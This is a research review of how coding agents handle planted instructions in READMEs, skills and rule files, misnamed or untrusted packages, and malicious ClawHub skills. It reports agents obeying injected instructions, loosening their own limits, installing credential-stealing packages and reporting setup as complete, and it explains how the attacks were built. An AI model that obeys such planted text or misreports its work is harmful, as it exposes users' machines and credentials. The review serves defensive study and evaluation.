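The scanners are nearly useless for detecting harmful instructions in README files. Installation instructions normally contain commands, file paths and addresses, so a scanner that flags these will flag nearly every README. Another scanner, BanSubstrings, looks for a short list of words that includes "test" and "hello".

False alarms matter because harmful files are presumably rare. Suppose one file in a thousand is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of the harmful files but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a thousand files, it will raise on average about ten false alarms and 0.9 correct ones. Only about one warning in twelve will be right, so users will soon stop reading them.

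Kao and colleagues conclude that neither kind of detector is reliable, which seems too pessimistic about the models. Three of the six models caught 80% to 90% of the altered files with no false alarms, even with a minimal prompt that the researchers describe as a lower bound. The percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests that the test set was small, so these results don't prove that false alarms are rare. The figures also cover only instructions written in the file itself, but a detector has to check everything the agent will read, including any page the file links to.

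GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were in both the simulation and the detector test. In the simulation, where they worked through a README as agents, they were among the models that complied in 46% to 79% of cases. In the detector test, where they were asked whether a README was safe, they caught 90% and 80% of the harmful ones. The tests differed in several ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can recognise an instruction as harmful and still follow it while working on a task. That gives some support to the step in SlowMist's guide where the user asks the agent to name any risks before deploying anything. The support is uneven, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the 85% result, caught only 30% of the harmful READMEs.

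### Harmful skills and rule files

An agent comes across a README while working on a project. Skills are closer to security guides, because the user adds them deliberately and the agent treats them as directions. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) built 1,070 harmful skills and tested them on eight combinations of harness and model. The harnesses were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. The skill was already in the agent's context in every run, so the study doesn't measure how often a harmful skill would get there.

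Qu and colleagues' main finding is that explicit orders to do something harmful succeeded 0% of the time, while harm written into the skill's documentation, which the agent drew on as it worked, succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time. The contrast is less stark than it looks, for two reasons.

- The researchers tested explicit orders on only one pairing, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The range for documentation covers all eight.
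- The range includes runs in which the agent wrote harmful code but never ran it. Counting only code that ran, the rates were 2.3% to 27.1%.

The like-for-like comparison is therefore 0% against 2.3% (25 of 1,070 skills), which is still a real difference. A model that refuses an openly malicious order may accept the same harmful instruction when it appears in the material the model is supposed to work from, and a security guide consists almost entirely of such material.

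Technical errors distort the range further. They ended more than 60% of runs in two pairings, and Qu and colleagues kept those runs in the denominator. Excluding them raises the rate for Codex with GPT-5.4 from 11.6%, the bottom of the range, to about 30%, and the rate for OpenHands with the model MiniMax-M2.5 from 27% to 76%. These corrected figures are rough because runs that crashed may differ from runs that finished, but the published figures for both pairings are too low, as the paper acknowledges.

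The harness made a large difference. GLM-4.7 ran the harmful code in 2.4% of cases under Claude Code and 27.1% under OpenHands, which in this study had no protection beyond the model's own caution. The number of skills that Sonnet 4.6 ran rose from 25 under Claude Code to 115 under OpenHands, a big change for someone whose machine is at stake. Qu and colleagues still argue that a well-trained model makes the harness nearly redundant, because only five of the skills that Sonnet refused under Claude Code ran under OpenHands. Most of the additional skills were presumably cases where the agent had written the harmful code under Claude Code without running it.

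The study also tested a scanner, which flagged 90.7% of these skills. Of the 99 it missed, 27 also got past the model. Qu and colleagues don't report how often the scanner flags harmless skills, so we don't know how useful it would be in practice. Combining models looks more promising. Under Claude Code, each of the three models let through between 13% and 20% of the skills, but only 1.6% got past all three. Adding a check by a different company's model could therefore catch much of what the first model misses.

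After Qu and colleagues reported their results, the OpenHands team added a warning to the agent's standing instructions that content from a repository is untrusted. The agent then refused three attacks that it had previously carried out. Three cases are too few to support firm conclusions, and the warning is a written rule, with the weaknesses that Hossain and Mahmud found in such rules. It would also be awkward to apply to a security guide, because the user has just asked the agent to trust it.

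An older study, *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), found success rates of 41% to 84% for attacks on coding editors. The researchers planted 314 harmful instructions in rule files, which developers often download from the web, and tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both editors could run commands without asking for approval. The researchers counted a run as a success if the agent executed a command that matched the attacker's purpose, even if it didn't finish the job. In a sample they checked by hand, 89.6% of the successes were complete.

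The user's request asked the agent to follow the rule file, much as a user might ask it to follow a security guide. The wording of the request made little difference. When Liu and colleagues tried the same 20 attacks with five different requests, between 15 and 19 succeeded each time. Some of the requests didn't mention the file, but the agent found it by itself and followed it.

### Why the rates can't be pooled

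It is tempting to average these figures into a single risk. The table shows why the average would mean nothing.

| Test | Document | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kao and colleagues, real agent | README | Private data reached an outside server | Up to 85% |
| Kao and colleagues, simulation | README | Agent called a function that would leak data | 46–79% |
| Qu and colleagues, all successes | Skill | Agent wrote or ran harmful code | 11.6–33.5% |
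| Qu and colleagues, code that ran | Skill | Agent ran harmful code | 2.3–27.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Rule file | Agent ran a matching command, even partially | 41–84% |

The rows differ in their standards, models and attacks. An agent that tried to send a private file but was stopped by a network block would be a failure by the first row's standard and a success by the second's. An agent that wrote harmful code but didn't run it would count in the third row but not the fourth. The researchers chose attacks to probe for weaknesses, so none of the rates estimates how often a README found on the web would cause harm.

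The same model can obey at different rates in different systems. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 69.1% of the instructions in Cursor and 52.2% in GitHub Copilot. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, showed a far wider gap, according to VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

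Any reported rate therefore needs to include the number of attempts. The same model, with the same interface and no safeguards, can have a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200. The second rate can't be calculated from the first. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would bring the total to 79%. It took 200, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others.

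In mid-2026, Mozilla's AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN and a demonstration called Friendly Fire each showed that attacks of this general kind can work. One success is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but a demonstration gives no success rate because it doesn't count successes against total attempts.

### Newer models and what their results leave out

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and the figures are much lower than those in the older studies. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes results from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, in which attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker adjusted to the model's behaviour and made 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also stated in the card that Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions,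 had the best result yet on an external injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 separate indirect attacks from direct ones, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. A harmful README is an indirect attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives averages for indirect attacks of 3.77% for the Sol version, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. For direct attacks on Sol, it gives about 0.05%.

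These numbers are for older models. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. According to the contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the system card for Fable 5.2 has a section on prompt injection in agents.

The 85% figure does not represent the risk of using an agent today, because models have clearly become better at ignoring planted instructions. Running ReadSecBench on a current model would show how much better. Even a low rate can affect many agents, since many may read the same document. If a thousand agents running Luna read the same harmful page and OpenAI's average applied to it, about 29 would obey.

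However, that average may not apply to setup documents. TechRepublic lists code repositories as one of several channels, along with emails, web pages, uploaded files and tool responses. The published averages combine OpenAI's different test environments, so an agent could do well on emails and badly on installation instructions without this being visible in the average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

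Security guides pose a harder problem than typical injection tests. In those tests, the planted instruction has nothing to do with what the user wanted, so an agent asked to summarise an email can do its job while ignoring every instruction in it. Models can learn to do this, and the falling rates suggest that they are learning it. But an agent asked to follow a guide can't ignore all of its instructions, so it has to judge each step on its merits.

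Luna shows how different these two abilities are. It obeyed an average of 2.94% of the attacks in OpenAI's indirect tests, but in Hossain and Mahmud's unprotected runs it loosened its own limits 22% of the time when the request described only a goal.

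## Do agents notice a wrong package name or an untrusted source?

Agents usually notice a wrong package name, but most install from an untrusted source without objecting, according to the most detailed experiment so far. The experiment used software packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that projects download from a registry. Nobody appears to have run the same test with security guides.

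### Typosquatting before agents

Typosquatting started with web addresses. *Infecting Systems by Typosquatting Programming Language Libraries* (2016) calls it an old trick of registering a domain name one typo away from a popular one. For his bachelor's thesis in 2016, Nikolai Tschacher uploaded packages with slightly misspelled names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the main registries for Python, JavaScript and Ruby. The packages reported each installation to him and warned the person who had made the mistake. According to the Linux news site LWN, he received reports from more than 17,000 internet addresses over about two months, 15,221 of them through PyPI. In 43% of cases the installer had administrator rights, so real malware could have taken over the machine.

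*A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) gives a real example of an imitation package, "loadsh", which copied the name of the popular JavaScript package lodash with two letters swapped. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) found that npm had no barrier against registering a name close to that of a very popular package.

People can install the wrong package by mistyping its name or, as *typosquatting in package managers* (2025) points out, by copying a wrong name from a tutorial. Copying matters more for agents, which rarely mistype names but constantly copy them from documents.

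### What Bagmar and Saraf tested

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested whether agents notice when a project's setup instructions lead them to the wrong software. They require three properties of a secure installation:

- **Authentic:** the package comes from a trusted source.
- **Intended:** its name is that of the package the developer needs.
- **Safe:** the requested version has no known, unpatched vulnerability.

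The tests used small Python projects that looked legitimate but had something wrong in their documentation or setup files. Of the twelve scenarios, six involved wrong names and three involved untrusted sources, one of which was tested in two variants. The other three involved versions with known vulnerabilities, a build file that redirected downloads, and an error message that recommended an unrelated package.

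Every agent received the same request to read the project, install what it needed and check that it worked, with no hint about security. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine pairings of harness and model, from four harnesses and seven models (counting Cursor's automatic model choice as one). Each pairing attempted most scenarios ten times. For four of the name scenarios and for the vulnerable versions, they used ten different packages with three runs each, because an agent that recognises one famous name may not recognise others.

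Each run was scored on which packages were on the machine at the end and where they had come from. An agent was counted as catching the problem only if it avoided or flagged it before installing anything. A warning after installation counted as a miss because a package can run code while it is being installed, so an attacker may already have the user's credentials. Agents installed a wrongly named package in 91 of the runs that used several packages, and 68 of those counted as misses even though the agent corrected or flagged the name afterwards.

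The agents also set up a few harmless projects as a control. They installed the right packages every time and gave no false warnings, so general suspicion alone doesn't explain what they caught in the main experiment. Bagmar and Saraf say, though, that these few projects don't establish a false-alarm rate.

### Names, sources and versions

The table adds up the four name scenarios that used ten packages each, the four source tests, and the vulnerable versions.

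| Harness and model | Wrong names caught (of 120) | Untrusted sources caught (of 40) | Vulnerable versions refused (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 120 | 40 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 96 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 106 | 10 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 120 | 24 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 115 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 119 | 1 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 119 | 10 | 0 |
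| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 120 | 4 | 0 |
| Cursor, automatic model | 74 | 2 | 0 |

The agents caught 92% of the wrong names and 35% of the untrusted sources. Cursor accounted for half of the missed names, so most of the other pairings did better than 92%. One of the four source tests raised the source rate, because all five Claude pairings caught the untrusted source in it every time. The rate falls to 18% without that test and without Opus in Claude Code, which caught everything.

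Bagmar and Saraf suggest that the difference comes from training data. Misspelled package names appear often in security advisories, whereas companies routinely download packages from their own servers, so an unusual source looks like ordinary configuration. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the pattern. If they're right, agents have roughly the opposite weakness to people, who have fallen for misspelled names for years. The study had no human comparison group, though, so it can't show whether people would do better at spotting untrusted sources.

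When an error message included an instruction to install an unrelated package, the agents refused every time, in every pairing. In the transcripts, agents noticed that the package was not in the project's own list of requirements. Bagmar and Saraf conclude that the same models lose this scepticism when an instruction arrives in a file that looks trustworthy.

No pairing refused to install a vulnerable version in any of 270 runs, although the models could describe the vulnerabilities when asked directly. Opus 4.8 named the problem after installing the package in 28 of 30 runs under Claude Code and 15 of 30 under Copilot CLI. A warning after installation is more useful here than it is for malicious code, because a vulnerable package does no harm until somebody exploits the flaw, so the developer still has time to update it.

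Bagmar and Saraf ran a smaller set of tests on JavaScript and Rust packages with Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5. Only Opus refused an untrusted source before installing, and only in one of the tests. They also asked Opus and GPT-5.5 to install 20 vulnerable packages in each of Python, Rust and JavaScript. Python's and Rust's installers print no security warnings, and neither model mentioned any vulnerabilities. The JavaScript installer prints warnings after installation, which Opus passed on in all 20 cases and GPT-5.5 in one. Users who rely on the agent's summary may therefore miss the installer's warnings.

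### What changes when only the harness changes

In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, Opus 4.8 caught an untrusted source in 10 of 10 runs under Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 runs under Copilot CLI with an identical copy of the project. In another variant of the test, Sonnet 4.6 caught the problem in 0 of 10 runs under Claude Code and 10 of 10 under Copilot CLI, so neither harness was consistently safer.

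They attribute the first result to Claude Code pausing before it runs a command, which gives the model a chance to act on its doubts, and the second to security advice in Copilot CLI's standing instructions. The experiment shows that the harness mattered but not which feature was responsible, because changing the harness changes the instructions, tools and order of work all at once. The runs were also non-interactive, with nobody to approve a command, so the pause may not be the full explanation.

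In the transcripts of the runs where Opus refused, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that collected credentials. In a failed run, Sonnet never looked inside the package and reported that setup was complete.

### What ten runs can show

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often an agent catches the problem. For a result of 6 out of 10, Bagmar and Saraf calculate a 95% interval from 31% to 83%. Two pairings that scored 4 and 6 might therefore have the same true rate, and even a score of 10 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate as low as 72%.

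The study still supports its main conclusions because most of the differences are large. In the scenarios with ten runs, 56 of the 72 results were unanimous, either 0 or 10. The interval for 9 out of 30 is about 17% to 48%, well below the lowest rate that fits 10 out of 10. But the main experiment had scored that pairing of Opus and Copilot CLI at 1 out of 10 on the same test. Chance could easily explain the difference, but someone who read only the main experiment's result would have thought the pairing much worse.

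Another limit is that most scenarios had only one example, which the agents attempted ten times. More runs would show whether an agent behaves consistently on that example, but not how it would respond to a different package from a different address.

### Security prompts

Bagmar and Saraf also tested whether adding security advice to the request would help. They wrote three versions, ranging from a general call for caution to specific directions for checking sources, and tried them on three OpenAI models in Codex CLI.

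| Advice in the request | Untrusted source caught | Vulnerable version caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| General | 33% | 0% |
| Moderate | 87% | 0% |
| Specific to sources | 93% | 0% |

Each percentage is based on 15 runs, five per model. The 93% is 14 out of 15, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 99%. Even so, there is clearly an improvement, though a narrow one. In one run, an agent remarked that the vulnerable version was quite old but installed it anyway.

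A different prompt, which told the agent to check versions against known vulnerabilities, raised refusals from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10. That test used Sonnet 4.6 and one package, so its results aren't directly comparable with the table, but they suggest that a prompt helps only with the danger it mentions. Hossain and Mahmud's written rules had the same weakness.

Asking for a review also helped Sonnet notice a malicious package. It installed the package from an untrusted source in all ten runs, then identified it every time when the user asked for a quick security review, but by then the package's code had run. Kao and colleagues' detectors showed the same gap between recognising a problem and acting on it. Both results are reasons to ask for the review before installation.

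Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge another weakness of security advice in a prompt. The agent reads the advice and the attacker's document together, so an attacker who knows about the advice can write the document to counter it. Bagmar and Saraf didn't test such an attacker.

### An automatic check before installation

Bagmar and Saraf's other remedy is a program of about 400 lines that intercepts installation commands before they run and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It checks whether the package exists, whether its name is suspiciously close to a popular one, whether it is less than thirty days old, whether its source is on a trusted list, and whether the version has known vulnerabilities. It also looks for changes of source in the project's files and configuration. If any check fails, the program blocks the command and returns the reason to the agent.

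The program caught 10 of the 11 scenarios that Bagmar and Saraf ran it on. It missed the misleading error message because the recommended package existed and looked normal. The program and the models' own refusals complement each other, since every model had refused that package but none had refused the vulnerable versions, which the program blocked.

The score probably overstates how well the program would work in general, because Bagmar and Saraf built it to catch these scenarios. For that reason, they describe the result as showing that the approach is feasible. The program also reads only one kind of installation command, so it would miss packages installed in other ways. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that a production version should check every package about to be installed.

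In a first test for false alarms, the name and source checks flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages, or 0.5%. All five had names one character away from another package's name. The rate could be higher for obscure packages. The 2019 study of npm found that comparing names did not work for very short ones, because nearly all of them resemble another package's name, and that harmless lookalikes would be hard for software to distinguish from attacks.

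### Do agents use provenance when it is available?

An agent could avoid some untrusted sources by checking evidence that the publisher supplies. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested whether agents do this without being told to. Shan made nine copies of each of six research software projects. Some copies came with a valid signature, a signed statement about how the software was built (an attestation), a list of its components, or a declaration of the project's official channels. Others had a signature or attestation from the wrong issuer, and one copy of each project had nothing added. Shan then had three models install the software and logged which files they opened and which commands they ran.

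The agents opened any of this evidence before deciding whether to install in only 9 of 1,920 trials, all with Claude Sonnet 5. They never ran a command to verify it, so they could not distinguish a forged signature from a real one. In a smaller test with more capable models, Claude Fable 5 opened none of the evidence in 50 trials, and GPT-5.6 opened none in 72.

Requiring approval made no visible difference either. Agents that had to request approval for each command opened the evidence in 3 of 960 trials, compared with 6 of 960 for agents that didn't. A script granted every request, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a person who reads the requests and sometimes refuses. The test machines also had no network access, so the agents couldn't run checks against public records. Still, they had signature files available and almost always ignored them. Shan concludes that the harness has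 to perform the verification, since neither the models nor the approval step did.

### Vulnerable and outdated versions in practice

The 270 vulnerable installations came from an experiment in which the project specified a vulnerable version. Agents also choose vulnerable versions themselves. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A safe version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices.

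Overall, agents' changes introduced 924 vulnerabilities and fixed 826, a net increase of 98. People's changes introduced 659 and fixed 1,975, a net decrease of 1,316. Singla and colleagues caution that agents and people may have been doing different work, which could explain much of the gap in fixes. For example, if maintainers do the security updates themselves and give agents new features to build, the agents will fix fewer vulnerabilities however well they choose versions.

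Rates are much higher when models name versions from memory. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python programming tasks. Of the tasks where a model specified versions, 36.7% to 55.7% included at least one version with a known vulnerability. Most of these vulnerabilities were public before the model's training data ended. These percentages count tasks, each of which may involve several packages, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2.46%.

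In Wang and colleagues' experiment, general safety instructions brought no meaningful improvement, while giving the models suitable versions from an outside source helped substantially. Bagmar and Saraf did succeed with a prompt about versions, but on a different task. Their agent had to judge one version that the project had already chosen, and it knew about the vulnerability. A model that has to pick a version unaided can't recall a release that came out after its training.

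*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) also gives this decision to a program instead of the model. The program looks up each package that an agent tries to add and blocks any version older than the latest. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs without the program, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. With the program, the agents switched to the latest release in 93% and 96% of the runs where they had first chosen an old one. The program also covers versions that an agent types directly into a project file, which Bagmar and Saraf's check misses.

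DeepSeek sometimes mistook the program's corrections for prompt injection, because the suggested versions were newer than anything in its training data and its harness didn't label their source. Opus didn't make this mistake, because Claude Code labels these messages as coming from a check that the user installed. Agents therefore need a reliable way to tell real safety messages from planted ones.

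Requiring the latest version can also be risky. Bagmar and Saraf mention a 2026 incident in which malicious versions of the LiteLLM package had more than 119,000 downloads in under three hours. An agent that required the newest release during those hours could have installed malware that an agent with an older version would have avoided.

### Names that models invent

Sometimes the model itself supplies the wrong name by recommending a package that has never existed. An attacker who registers that name can then supply malware to anyone who follows the recommendation. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented the problem in 2023, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), and Seth Larson suggested the term "slopsquatting" in April 2025.

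*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) is the standard early measurement of how often models invent package names. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open-source models did not exist. The researchers collected 205,474 different invented names.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test on five models from late 2025 and early 2026. In the current version, from November, invented names made up between 3.6% and 5.0% of all packages mentioned. Commercial models have therefore barely improved, but the open model in the group, DeepSeek V3.2, now does about as well as the others. Small open models can do far worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) measured a rate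 of 39% for a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters.

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Few people seem to be exploiting this. Within six months, someone had registered real packages under about 1% of the invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

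In Bagmar and Saraf's control test, by contrast, all seven models worked out the right package name in every run. The project used the Python package Celery, but its documentation didn't name the package to install. Celery is well known, so this was an easy test, and testing one package can't show that agents never invent names. But Churilov's models answered from memory, while an agent can read the project's code and look up a name before installing it. The rates of 3.6% to 5.0% probably overstate the risk for agents that do so.

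An invented package name is more dangerous once somebody writes it down, because agents that follow the document can try to install the package without inventing the name themselves. This happened with react-codeshift, a name that a model had apparently formed by merging the names of two real packages. It first appeared in a set of 47 AI-written skills. According to TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained*, it had spread to 237 repositories, and agents were still trying to install it every day before Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered it in January 2026.

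### From packages to security templates

A security template should have the same three properties: it should come from the publisher it names, be the template the user meant to get, and have no known mistakes for the software's current version. No study has tested whether agents check any of this, so what follows is inferred from how agents handle packages.

Agents will probably be poor at checking where a guide comes from. If an agent installs software from an unfamiliar address because a README gives that address, it will probably also accept a copy of SlowMist's guide from any account that hosts one. It may just as readily follow a line in the guide that adds a new source of skills. Agents are also likely to accept outdated advice. The agents accepted versions of very popular packages that had published vulnerabilities, and there is no comparable public list of mistakes in security guides.

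Agents' success with package names may not carry over to OpenClaw and its guides. Models have often seen the names of popular packages in training, but OpenClaw is recent and has already changed names, and its guides are newer still. A model that has never seen the correct name can't tell when a name is wrong. An automatic check would also struggle, because no registry lists all the genuine guides.

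Guides have an advantage over packages because the agent reads the whole text before acting on it. Every agent therefore has a chance to spot a problem, as Opus did when it looked inside the malicious package. However, a line that widens a permission looks much more innocent than code that collects passwords. A late warning may also be useful, since the user can often reverse a setting before anything exploits it.

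The user's own request could make agents less careful. Opus 4.8 caught all 240 wrong names it encountered in project files, but Bagmar and Saraf reproduce a conversation in which a user asked it to install a misspelled package and it did so without checking. When the user questioned this, Opus listed all the checks it should have made. The package was harmless, and a single conversation is weak evidence. But a user who pastes in a guide and asks the agent to apply it is vouching for the guide, much as this user vouched for the package.

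## Which attacks through instruction files have been seen in real use?

In the largest known attack through instruction files, attackers published hundreds of harmful skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, in late January and early February 2026. Most of these skills were designed to trick the user, rather than the agent, into installing malware. In a handful of later cases, an agent carried out the harmful step itself. None of these cases is known to have begun with a security guide, so any conclusions about guides are inferences.

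### False setup steps on ClawHub

The attackers disguised the skills as tools people were already looking for. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January and aimed mainly at cryptocurrency traders. A much larger group followed between 31 January and 2 February. The security company Koi (2026) audited the whole marketplace and found other malicious skills that offered YouTube summaries, stock prices, links to Google Workspace and automatic updates.

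The documentation looked professional and often ran to hundreds of lines, but one section listed a component that users had to install first. Windows users had to download and open a program, and Mac users had to copy a command from a web page into the terminal. Either step installed malware that collected saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a malicious skill that claimed to offer Yahoo Finance data. No antivirus engine flagged it, because the malware was on another site and the skill contained almost no code, only instructions for getting it. A security guide also consists of instructions, so a malicious one could probably pass an antivirus scan just as easily.

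One skill imitated the official tool for managing ClawHub skills. According to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, the attacker promised faster publishing, and the skill had 7,743 downloads when a Snyk researcher identified it on 2 February. ClawHub removed it on 3 February, but later that day another Snyk researcher found that the attacker had returned with a renamed version, which soon had nearly 100 installations.

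Koi counted 29 skills whose names imitated the tool's. Some were misspelled, but the one Snyk found was called "clawhub", the marketplace's own name. A check for misspellings could have passed it, because only the publisher was wrong. Someone looking for an official security guide could likewise trust one that has the right name but comes from the wrong publisher.

### Why the counts differ

Several groups counted the harmful skills within days of each other and reached different totals.

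| Count by | Skills examined | Date | Harmful skills | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | All 2,857 on ClawHub | Early February | 341 | 335 from one campaign |
| VirusTotal | More than 3,016 | 2 February | "Hundreds" | 314 from one account |
| OpenSourceMalware | Not given | Up to 3 February | 386 | 354 from one account |
| Koi, updated | More than 10,700 | 16 February | 824 | Not given |

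These counts mostly cover the same skills, so adding them would count many skills more than once. VirusTotal's 314 skills and OpenSourceMalware's 354 belong to the same account, hightower6eu. VirusTotal noted that its count was still growing, and OpenSourceMalware updated its list a day later, which probably explains much of the gap. Koi's list also overlaps heavily with OpenSourceMalware's. OpenSourceMalware names 28 versions of an automatic updater from that account, and 26 of those names are also in Koi's list.

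The two companies also grouped the skills differently. Koi did not count three skills as part of the main campaign because they used a different fake component. OpenSourceMalware grouped skills by the server that supplied the malware, and those three used the same server as the rest.

OpenSourceMalware's total could be 386 or 414. The text of its report gives 386 as the size of the second group, but the table that adds up to 386 includes accounts from the first group. The table also seems to include at least one skill that the report marks as not malicious.

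Auditors also have to decide what makes a skill malicious. VirusTotal separated skills with careless security from those built to do harm, and its count of 314 includes only the harmful ones. *ClawdPwned*, an audit published on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, judged 49 of 2,556 skills "likely malicious", or 1.9%, compared with 11.9% in Koi's first audit. The 49 include a skill that collects full credit card details and makes purchases by itself, which another auditor might have classified as reckless. The two percentages may also describe different versions of the marketplace, because an audit of skills collected before the second group appeared would find far fewer malicious ones.

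The 341 uploads contained far fewer distinct attacks, because the attackers uploaded the same skill dozens of times under slightly different names. Koi's count more than doubled in February, but the share of skills that were harmful fell from 11.9% to about 7.7% because the marketplace grew faster.

None of these figures is a count of victims, and even downloads are a poor substitute. OpenSourceMalware attributed almost 7,000 downloads to hightower6eu, while Levi (2026), who found the attack independently on 1 February, reported about 6,880 for nine skills from a single attacker. Someone who downloaded a skill became a victim only if they also followed the false setup step on a computer where the malware worked. Some of the downloads may have been by researchers, or by the same person more than once.

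Sophos (2026) has better evidence on victims, from a review of security incidents among its customers in the year to the end of June 2026. Of 86 cases tagged as involving AI, the review confirmed 34, and nearly all of those involved fake AI websites or software that infected users' computers. Sophos monitors organisations that pay for its service, so its figures would probably not include a home user infected through ClawHub. Still, the review suggests that attackers have had more success with fake AI products than with instructions to agents.

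### What the marketplace changed

OpenSourceMalware had contacted ClawHub's administrators several times, but most of the skills it had reported were still available in early February. At about that time, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink (2026).

The larger change was automatic scanning. OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would check every skill on publication, using a language model that reads the instructions as well as the code. ClawHub automatically approves skills rated benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. Every active skill is rescanned daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that this was "not a silver bullet", since harmful instructions in plain language don't match any virus signature.

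Unit 42 (2026), the research team of Palo Alto Networks, looked for skills that got past the new checks. Between February and May, it found five:

- Two skills for financial traders used the same kind of false setup step as the January attack, with a new server and different malware. The attacker published them on 17 May.
- One skill delivered the original malware and evaded both of ClawHub's scanners. The security company JFrog had disclosed it in March, but it was still available in mid-May.
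- One skill made the agent recommend financial products through links that earned its publisher a commission.
- One skill had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet, as part of a scheme to inflate the price of a new token.

ClawHub deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June, it announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. The scanners missed some attacks, but we can't estimate how often this happens because Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined.

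The commission skill is the most relevant to security guides. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without changing the skill, so scanning the skill again every day wouldn't reveal the change. Daily scans would also miss changes to a guide that updated itself, as Moltbook's instructions do.

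### Did a person or an agent run the harmful step?

Which protections help depends on who runs the harmful step. An approval prompt, a sandbox or a network block may stop a command that the agent runs, but limits on the agent don't apply when a person pastes the command into their own command line.

Security researchers disagree about whether the ClawHub attackers intended their false setup steps for the user or the agent. Koi, VirusTotal and OpenSourceMalware describe the steps as directions to the user. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) compares them to ClickFix, a trick that persuades people to run harmful commands on their own computers. But Unit 42 describes the steps as instructions to the agent, and Levi considers the campaign an attack on agents through the text they read.

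The steps could have been meant for the user or the agent, because the agent reads the same file and may offer to do the setup itself. But Koi, VirusTotal and OpenSourceMalware don't report any infected computer where an agent had done this. The steps also asked the reader to open a command-line window and paste something in, which suggests that the attackers mainly had people in mind.

A few of the skills carried the attack in their own code, so neither a person nor an agent had to follow a false instruction. In two that Koi found, the code of a working search tool secretly gave the attacker control of the computer during normal use. Another, presented as a weather tool, sent the agent's stored credentials to an outsider.

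In the clearest documented infection, the security company Field Effect (2026) detected malware on a customer's Mac on 23 April 2026. Someone had tricked the user into having a coding agent install it, and the agent, Claude Code running in the Cursor editor, executed all the malicious commands. Within two minutes of the first download, the malware had prompted the user for their password, collected private data and sent it to the attackers. It then installed a lasting backdoor with administrator rights, probably using the stolen password.

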